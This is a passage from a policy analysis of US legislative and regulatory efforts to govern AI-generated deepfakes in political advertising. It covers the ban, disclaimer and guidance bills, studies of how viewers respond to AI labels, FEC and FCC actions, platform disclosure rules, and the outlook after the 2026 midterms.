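The March 2024 text required a label on any covered communication containing substantially AI-generated media. The substitute requires one only when a person "makes a disbursement" to finance the communication. Musk's post used a candidate's cloned voice during the period the bill covers, which meets the other conditions, but sharing a video on X costs nothing. Kohls's upload is a slightly closer case because he may have paid for voice-cloning software. The FEC would have to decide whether a software subscription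 counts as financing a communication, though Kohls had already labeled his upload.

The payment requirement spares ordinary users and should make the bill easier to defend in court, but it also excludes the case Klobuchar used to argue for the bill. The bill would do more for reposts of paid ads, because its safe harbor requires a written notice permanently affixed to the ad. That notice would normally stay with the clip, unlike the word "parody" in the title of Kohls's video.

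Klobuchar also said that the bill was on solid constitutional ground because the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld disclosure laws. In *Citizens United* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld FECA's requirement that ads identify their sponsors, so the bill starts with more support in precedent than the ban bill does. But an AI label describes how an ad was made rather than who is trying to influence viewers, and the Court has not decided whether the government has as strong an interest in requiring that disclosure.

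### What labels do to viewers

Klobuchar accepted at the hearing that a label on every ad would be meaningless. The experiments since then suggest that viewers who notice a label may hold it against the sponsor, whether or not the ad is deceptive.

Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed about 1,000 people ads from fictional candidates, some with an AI label. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that the label made people rate the promoted candidate as less trustworthy and less appealing. In attack ads, it hurt the candidate who sponsored the ad rather than the target. One version of the label, based on Michigan's law, told viewers that the video showed speech or conduct that never occurred, while another, based on Florida's, said only that AI had helped to make it. Participants preferred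 Florida's broader approach of labeling any use of AI. As many as 37 percent did not remember seeing a label.

The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) made two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate, one of them with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. It showed each version with and without a notice that AI had "manipulated or generated" the ad. Approval fell sharply when the notice appeared, even on the version made without AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Large type reduced trust, and many viewers missed the notice in small type. The AAPC's members make political ads and have an obvious interest in lighter rules, but testing the notice on an ad made without AI was a good way to isolate its effect.

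*Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), defends labels against this kind of finding by attributing the loss of trust to misleading content rather than to the disclosure. That cannot explain the drop for the ad without AI, whose content was the same with and without the notice. Still, those viewers had been told that the ad might be manipulated, so it was reasonable for them to trust it less. Part of the problem is the notice's wording, which covers both a fabricated confession and a synthetic voice reading the candidate's own script. The wording in the disclaimer bill's safe harbor also covers both.

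Labels do not always have this effect. MediaScience, a research company, tested four kinds of label on commercial video ads and found that none reduced any measure of performance, according to TV Technology's *Study*. Results for written material are mixed. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) surveyed 3,861 people for *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* and found that a label made a news article about a proposed policy seem less accurate but had limited other effects. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that labels did not make policy arguments less persuasive, although nearly all participants believed the labels. A label may therefore lose a candidate some goodwill without undoing the message's effect. These experiments tested reactions to individual items, so they do not show whether people would ignore labels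 if most ads had them.

In May 2026, 48 percent of the 33 AI-made ads covered in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* had an AI notice. By September the project had found 164 such ads, and only 31 percent had a notice, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The researchers find some of the ads by searching for the notice, so the true share is probably lower.

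A labeled ad may still disclose its use of AI late. Ken Paxton's campaign for the Senate in Texas ran an ad in which a synthetic James Talarico, his Democratic opponent, appears to rewrite the Book of Genesis. Talarico had made the remarks, but the scene was invented. The notice appears at the 20-second mark (Dale Leal, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, 2026). Under the disclaimer bill's safe harbor, the notice would have been on screen from the start.

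### The FEC's interpretive rule and its missing quorum

In 2023 Public Citizen petitioned the FEC for a rule confirming that FECA's ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies to deceptive AI ads. In June the commissioners deadlocked on whether to invite public comments, and some doubted their authority to regulate AI ads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024). Public Citizen filed a second petition in July. This time the commission agreed to take comments, and it received more than 2,000.

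In September 2024, fourteen months after the second petition, the FEC declined to write a new regulation and issued an interpretive rule instead. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) summarizes the rule. The ban is "technology neutral", so it applies to AI-assisted media just as it does to forged signatures, and the commission will consider individual cases as they arise. The vote was 5–1. According to AAPC's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, the chairman stressed that the rule was non-binding guidance and created no new prohibition.

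Two Democratic commissioners, Lindenbaum and Broussard, called the interpretive rule an important and bipartisan step in *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 USC 30124*. Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, had dismissed the draft as a "punt" in the group's *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*. Weissman's description seems more accurate, because the rule left the statute as narrow as before. The statute still excludes Kohls and independent groups except in fundraising. It does cover Paxton's campaign, but a complainant would have to show that the campaign passed itself off as speaking for Talarico, which is difficult when the ad attacks him and discloses the AI.

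For most of the midterm campaign, the FEC could not have ruled on such a complaint. It lost its quorum of four in the spring of 2025, after two Republican commissioners resigned and Trump fired Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat. Another Republican left later that year. The two remaining Democrats could not hold meetings, issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement actions, though the staff kept publishing campaign finance reports. By December 2026, more than 300 enforcement matters were pending, and roughly a third were approaching the five-year limit for civil penalties, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026).

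The Rules Committee approved two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in a party-line vote on 1 December, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). Greenwood expected the full Senate to confirm them on 7 December. That would give the FEC four members, two from each party, so every major decision would have to be unanimous.

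These vacancies matter for the disclaimer bill because it relies on the FEC for both rules and fines. Its labeling duty would apply from the day of enactment, even without regulations. If Congress had passed it in the summer of 2025, advertisers would have had no official criteria for "substantially generated" throughout the midterm campaign, and the FEC could not have fined them. Complainants could only have gone through the courts, which is slow.

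### The Biden robocall and the FCC

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone calls, acted faster on AI voices. Its main case was the fake Biden call that went out two days before New Hampshire's January 2024 primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned it while working for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals for the nomination. Phillips's campaign denied knowing about the plan. A magician made the recording for $150, and the caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

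Less than three weeks later, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers therefore need the recipient's prior consent to use one in a robocall. The ruling applies whether or not the voice imitates anybody, and it required no new legislation.

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, not for cloning Biden's voice. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025. The heaviest penalty for the best-known political deepfake of 2024 came from a law that isn't about AI, which supports Chilson's argument for rules that apply regardless of the tool. The $6 million fine was 120 times the disclaimer bill's maximum for a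 single ad. The bill would have required a spoken AI notice in the call, which Kramer was unlikely to include.

The FCC had less success with labels. In July 2024 it proposed that broadcasters and some other licensees announce on air when a political ad contained AI-generated content, and record this in their public files on political advertising. The proposal could have covered issue ads, which campaign finance law mostly does not regulate, but it did not extend to ads on social media. Sean Cooksey, the FEC's Republican chairman, complained to the FCC that the rule would intrude on the FEC's jurisdiction and confuse people before the election, while Weintraub, then vice chair, welcomed the FCC's expertise, according to the Congressional Research Service. Brendan Carr, who had voted against the proposal, became FCC chairman in January 2025. In September 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project noted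 that there was still no federal mandate for AI disclaimers in political ads.

### Pressure on the platforms

In October 2023 Klobuchar and Clarke also wrote to the heads of Meta and X to ask what rules they had for AI-made political ads. Google had announced the month before that election advertisers would have to disclose realistic synthetic content. In November Meta announced a similar requirement, to begin in 2024, for ads that show a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. The letter may have sped up Meta's decision, but Google's example and the coming election already gave it enough reason to act. X, which had recently started to accept political ads again, relied on its general policy against deceptive synthetic media.

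In February 2024, twenty companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord on deceptive election AI at the Munich Security Conference. They promised to work on detecting fakes and tracing their origin, and to respond to fakes on their services. The accord covered false information about when, where and how to vote as well as faked candidates, so it would have applied to an AI version of Simon's leaflet. But it was voluntary, did not require signatories to remove or label anything, and applied only to the 2024 elections. Mark Warner of Virginia, a Democrat on the Rules Committee, wrote to the signatories that May to ask what they had done to carry it out. After Musk, who owns X, shared the Harris video that July, Klobuchar told the Senate that X's own rules should have required a label.

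By 2026 disclosure rules for political ads were common on the large platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube (*AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, 2026). In July both Meta and Google expanded their labeling of ads in general. Meta's updated tags cover AI-made elements from its own tools and from other companies' tools (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds updated disclosure tags for AI-generated ads*). Google began to detect and label AI-made ads automatically with SynthID, its watermarking system (Hutchinson, 2026, *Google adds AI creation disclosure for ads*). Watermark detection doesn't work on media that was never watermarked, so the platforms still depend partly on advertisers to disclose AI use honestly.

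Two videos from the Texas primaries show how uneven disclosure can be. YouTube put an "altered or synthetic content" notice on an obvious parody that showed Trump as a baby. Senator John Cornyn posted a more sophisticated AI video of his rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog" with no disclosure, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

Meta also blocked new ads about politics, elections and social issues from 27 October 2026 through election day on 3 November. Ads that had already appeared at least once could continue, but advertisers could not change their content (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta outlines political ad restrictions*). This kept new paid deepfakes off Facebook and Instagram in the last week. But if a candidate's opponent had launched a deepfake ad on 26 October, it could keep running unless Meta took it down, and the candidate could not buy a new ad there to answer it.

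## The May 2024 committee votes and what became of the three bills

While Klobuchar worked on the bills, Schumer led a separate effort to decide what the Senate should do about AI in general. He worked with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four called themselves the Senate AI Working Group. They arranged three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023 and held nine "AI Insight Forums" that fall. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta attended the first forum.

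The fifth forum, on 8 November, dealt with elections and democracy. The participants included Michigan's chief election official, a Democrat, and Utah's, a Republican, according to Axios' *Elections and privacy featured in next AI forums* (2023). Klobuchar later told the Senate that participants had reached a consensus that federal legislation was necessary and that disclaimers would sometimes not be enough. Schumer was more cautious in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), describing the goal as a better understanding of the problem, not "a single solution".

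Klobuchar also told reporters that Microsoft, Meta and Google had endorsed her legislation at the forum. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer artificial intelligence forums address elections and privacy* reports this as support for the ban bill but describes it as a disclaimer rule, so it is unclear what the companies had endorsed. In July 2024, Klobuchar listed OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce as corporate supporters of the ban, but not Meta or Google.

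### The Senate roadmap

The working group published its conclusions in a 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024, a few hours before the Rules Committee's markup. The roadmap named eight priorities for Senate committees. On elections, it encouraged committees and AI companies to "advance effective watermarking and digital content provenance". A watermark is a hidden signal that software can detect in a file, and provenance data records the file's origin and edit history.

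None of the three bills required either of these. Schumer told the Senate in July that the ban and disclaimer bills reflected good ideas from the roadmap, but this is true only loosely, in that disclaimers and watermarks are both ways to tell people about AI. Young was more exact on the day the roadmap was released. He said the group had found some agreement on elections but "didn't endorse any specific election bills", according to The Hill's *Election-related AI bills test bipartisan support for regulation* (2024). The roadmap left it to the committees to decide whether to ban deepfakes, label them or do neither.

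### The votes of 15 May

The committee approved the guidance bill 11–0 and the ban and disclaimer bills 9–2 each. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that six of the committee's eight Republicans were absent. Absent members could record a position by proxy, but the totals did not include proxies. McConnell supported the guidance bill and opposed the other two by proxy, according to Axios, and Ted Cruz of Texas also opposed those two by proxy. The 9–2 margin therefore understates the opposition to both bills. If all eight Republicans had attended and voted no, the result would have been 9–8.

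The bills with Republican sponsors won no Republican votes because those sponsors, Hawley, Collins and Murkowski, did not sit on the committee. Klobuchar indirectly acknowledged the problem when she said that the bills had significant bipartisan support "outside of this committee", as Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security* reports.

The Republicans on the committee included some of the Senate's firmest opponents of campaign finance regulation. McConnell had tried to overturn the 2002 campaign finance law at the Supreme Court. He argued that the ban and disclaimer bills could "tamper" with a well-developed system for taking down false ads and create definitions that covered much more than deepfakes.

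### Fischer's case and the replies

Fischer agreed that deepfakes were a problem but thought both bills restricted too much else. She objected most to the ban covering unpaid speech, which she called unprecedented in fifty years of federal campaign finance law, Lauren Feiner reported in The Verge. This was probably her best point, because FECA mostly regulates money, and since 2006 the FEC has exempted most unpaid online political activity by individuals. The committee limited the disclaimer bill, but not the ban, to paid communications.

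She also thought terms such as "materially deceptive" would leave people unsure which speech was legal. The burden would fall on those who use AI "to create political speech, not tech companies", according to CyberScoop's *Three bills governing AI in elections pass Senate committee*.

Fischer's third argument was that the states were better placed to act. Campaigns could already use state law against fraudulent and defamatory ads, whether or not AI had produced them, and she thought this might get an ad removed faster than the federal process in the bills. That is plausible for an outside group's ad, which a television station can refuse to run, but less so for a candidate's ad, which federal law forbids broadcasters to censor. Courts are also reluctant to block speech before a defamation trial, and few trials finish before an election.

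Klobuchar answered the complaint about federal control by saying that "we do not preempt the state laws", meaning that the bills would not override them. This is right for state and local races, which the bills did not cover, but less certain for federal races. Both bills would amend FECA, which has long contained a clause overriding state law "with respect to election to Federal office". Courts have generally read the clause narrowly, but a person sued by a Senate candidate under Texas or Minnesota deepfake law could still argue that the new federal ban had displaced the state law.

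Klobuchar asked her colleagues to imagine an ad in which they appeared to say something they had never said. Warner, who also chaired the Intelligence Committee, feared the country might be less protected in 2024 than in 2020. He said foreign adversaries had learned that interference was cheap, and Americans had become more willing to believe outrageous theories. He did not think the technology companies' voluntary commitments were enough.

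Warner's worry was reasonable, but the two bills were a poor answer to it. A candidate could not easily sue an anonymous operative in Moscow or Tehran, and that operative would not add a disclaimer. Warner's argument also did not address Fischer's objection about unpaid speech by Americans. Klobuchar offered to work through colleagues' specific concerns so that the bills could pass "in some way in the next few months".

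### The guidance bill

The guidance bill attracted no opposition because it asked very little of anybody. U.S. Congress' *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2024) would give the EAC 60 days after enactment to publish voluntary guidelines for state and local election offices. The EAC would have to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. The guidelines would cover four subjects:

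- the risks and benefits of using AI to run elections
- the cybersecurity risks that AI creates for election offices
- how AI-generated information affects the sharing of accurate election information, and how offices should respond
- how AI-generated information can spread disinformation that undermines trust in elections

The third subject includes chatbot errors like the false polling address in Klobuchar's demonstration at the hearing. But the guidance bill provided no money and set no penalties, and election offices could ignore the guidelines.

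At the markup, the committee added an amendment from Laphonza Butler, a California Democrat, that required the EAC to study how people and election offices had used AI in the 2024 federal elections, and with what effects. The EAC had to report by 5 November 2025, a year after the election, and then update the guidelines as appropriate. This may have been the most useful part of the bill, given how little the witnesses at the 2023 hearing knew about the effects of deepfakes.

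If the bill had become law on 31 July 2024, the guidelines would have been due on 29 September, after the deadline for election offices to send ballots to military and overseas voters.

The EAC did not need the bill to give advice, and had already published a toolkit on AI for election officials. In February 2024 it also decided that states could spend federal election security grants on countering AI-generated disinformation, according to *Senate Rules Committee considers elections and AI legislation*, an article by Silvan, Mellerio and Dowdall for the National Association of Counties. The bill would have added a deadline, NIST's expertise and a duty to carry out the study.

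### The floor requests of July 2024

On 31 July, with less than 100 days until the election, Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass the ban and disclaimer bills by unanimous consent. Schumer spoke in favor of both. Fischer objected to each, and neither bill advanced.

One objection was enough because a unanimous consent request asks the Senate to set aside its usual procedure, and any senator may refuse. According to the Congressional Record, each request would have had the Senate take up the bill, adopt the committee's substitute and pass it with no debate and no recorded vote. Schumer could then have scheduled the bills himself, but he would have needed 60 votes to end debate. Democrats and the independents allied with them held 51 seats, so even if all of them had voted yes on both bills, along with Hawley, Collins and Murkowski, he would have been six votes short. He never tried, and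 doing so would also have taken several days of floor time shortly before an election.

Fischer's explanations were brief. She said the ban bill recycled parts of the For the People Act, a Democratic package on voting and campaign finance that Senate Republicans had blocked in 2021. She compared the disclaimer bill to the DISCLOSE Act, which would require political groups to name large donors, and the Honest Ads Act, which would extend rules for broadcast political ads to the internet. She called all these earlier bills partisan.

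The comparison with the Honest Ads Act has some basis, since the disclaimer bill would also extend federal rules to many more online ads. But "partisan" was not quite fair, because the late John McCain, a Republican, was one of that act's original sponsors. Her description of the ban bill was less accurate. She said it would prohibit political ads that contained AI-generated audio or visuals, including the output of common editing programs. She left out the reasonable-person test, although the vague term "materially" gave her some reason to worry about harmless edits.

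Klobuchar replied that Hawley would never have put his name to a radical bill. She told Fischer she still hoped they could work something out in the fall "at least for this bill", meaning the disclaimer bill, but they did not. Her comment suggests she thought the ban would be harder to pass.

Klobuchar did not ask for unanimous consent on the guidance bill that day, and nobody seems to have asked later. This is puzzling because the bill was the obvious candidate. McConnell had supported it, and no committee member had opposed it. A senator outside the committee may have objected privately, or Klobuchar may have wanted to save an easy bill to pair with the harder ones. Neither she nor Schumer mentioned it as a fallback.

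On 14 August, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) sent its estimate of what the bills would cost the government. CBO's *S. 2770, Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2024) covers all three bills, although its title names only one. The estimate was unlikely to change Fischer's mind because she had not objected to the bills' cost.

The Republican-controlled House never brought its versions of the ban and guidance bills to a vote. Derek Kilmer, a Washington Democrat, and Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, led the House version of the ban bill, and the guidance bill gained a House companion two days before the Senate markup. All three Senate bills expired on 3 January 2025.

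### The bills under a Republican Senate

Republicans took control of the Senate that month, and McConnell became chairman of the Rules Committee. In March 2025, Klobuchar and her four co-sponsors reintroduced the ban bill, which McConnell had voted against. The guidance bill, which he had voted for, followed in July, again with Collins as its Republican sponsor. He does not appear to have held a hearing or a vote on either bill. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the ban bill as "Introduced" in August 2026, along with a House companion from Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat.

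In January 2026, according to the same tracker, the Senate passed a bill by Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, that would let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of them made without their consent. The ban bill also relies on lawsuits by the person depicted. The Senate evidently accepted that remedy, which suggests that the ban bill's real difficulty is its effect on political speech.

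The disclaimer bill took longer to return. Joe Morelle of New York, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles federal elections, introduced the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in July 2026 with four other Democrats. No senator seems to have reintroduced it, so Murkowski's name was no longer on it.

By then Democrats had also proposed two other approaches.

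| Bill | Latest version | Introduced | Lead sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban bill | S. 1213 | March 2025 | Klobuchar (D), Hawley (R) |
| Guidance bill | S. 2346 | July 2025 | Klobuchar (D), Collins (R) |
| FAIR Elections Act | S. 4774 | June 2026 | Merkley (D), Padilla (D) |
| Disclaimer bill | H.R. 9922 | July 2026 | Morelle (D) |
| AI Ads Act | S. 5135 and H.R. 9985 | July 2026 | Schiff (D), Khanna (D) |

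Merkley introduced the FAIR Elections Act with Alex Padilla of California, who had succeeded Klobuchar as the committee's senior Democrat. *Padilla, Merkley Seek New Election Safeguards Amid Growing Misuse of AI*, from Padilla's office, lists the bill's main provisions. The bill would ban false AI-generated content about when, where or how to vote if the distributor knows it is false and intends to stop someone from voting. It would also ban deepfakes of election workers. The bill would finally cover an AI version of the leaflet that Simon described in 2023.

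This prohibition closely resembles the Minnesota law on false voting information that the Eighth Circuit found probably unconstitutional two months later. Limiting the ban to AI would not obviously help, since courts could ask why the same lie should be legal when told without AI. Few Republicans would vote for the bill to get a rule on deepfakes, because much of it would stop the federal government from checking state voter rolls against federal databases, as the Trump administration was doing.

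The AI Ads Act is closer to what Potter recommended at the hearing. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, first introduced it while in the House, and Ro Khanna, also of California, sponsored the new House version. The bill would make the two changes to FECA's fraud rule that the FEC had long requested, according to Schiff's office (*Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill*, 2026). It would cover everyone who falsely claims to act for a candidate and drop the damage requirement. The bill's references to AI add less because of the FEC's 2024 interpretive rule.

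For supporters worried about the First Amendment, this may be the most promising of the five bills. It covers people who pose as a campaign, so it is closer to an ordinary fraud law than a general ban on convincing fakes would be. But like the existing rule, it would not cover many attack ads, because their sponsors do not claim to speak for the target.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

Fischer's argument that the states could handle deepfakes depends on Congress leaving their laws in place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026, however, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

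That draft should have little effect on elections. It concerns state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), whereas most election laws regulate how people use the finished image or recording. A White House proposal from the same month could matter more. Stan reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026) that the administration was offering to support several online safety bills if Congress blocked state AI laws. One of them, the NO FAKES Act, would give people rights over AI replicas of their voices and likenesses.

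A broad version of that trade could remove state election rules without replacing them, unless it included an exception. By late September, Congress was not close to any such deal. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms concerned electricity costs.

### After the 2026 midterms

House Democrats said in May 2026 that they would push for rules on AI in political ads if they won the House. Morelle told Axios that this would "absolutely" be a priority for him (*Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads*, 2026). The party won both chambers in November, with at least 54 Senate seats, according to Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026).

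The same election will take two of the bills' main sponsors out of the Senate. Klobuchar won the race for governor of Minnesota with about 55 percent of the vote, according to Skinner's *Amy Klobuchar exits Senate* (2026), and will take office on 4 January 2027. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) reported that Collins lost her seat in Maine to Troy Jackson, a Democrat. The guidance bill therefore loses both senators who introduced it in 2024. The ban bill keeps Hawley, whose term runs until 2031, but needs a new lead Democratic sponsor.

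Either Klobuchar or the outgoing governor, Tim Walz, will appoint her Senate successor, depending on when she resigns. MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar is Minnesota’s next governor. What happens to her Senate seat?* (2026) names Steve Simon, who testified at the 2023 hearing, as one possible choice.

The reintroduced bills will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them in its last weeks. Padilla is in line to chair the Rules Committee after that, so the next markup could well start from the FAIR Elections Act rather than from Klobuchar's bills. Democrats will still need Republican votes. Their 54 seats, plus Hawley's vote for a ban or Murkowski's for disclaimers, would give them 55 of the 60 votes needed to end debate. Trump could also veto whatever passed.
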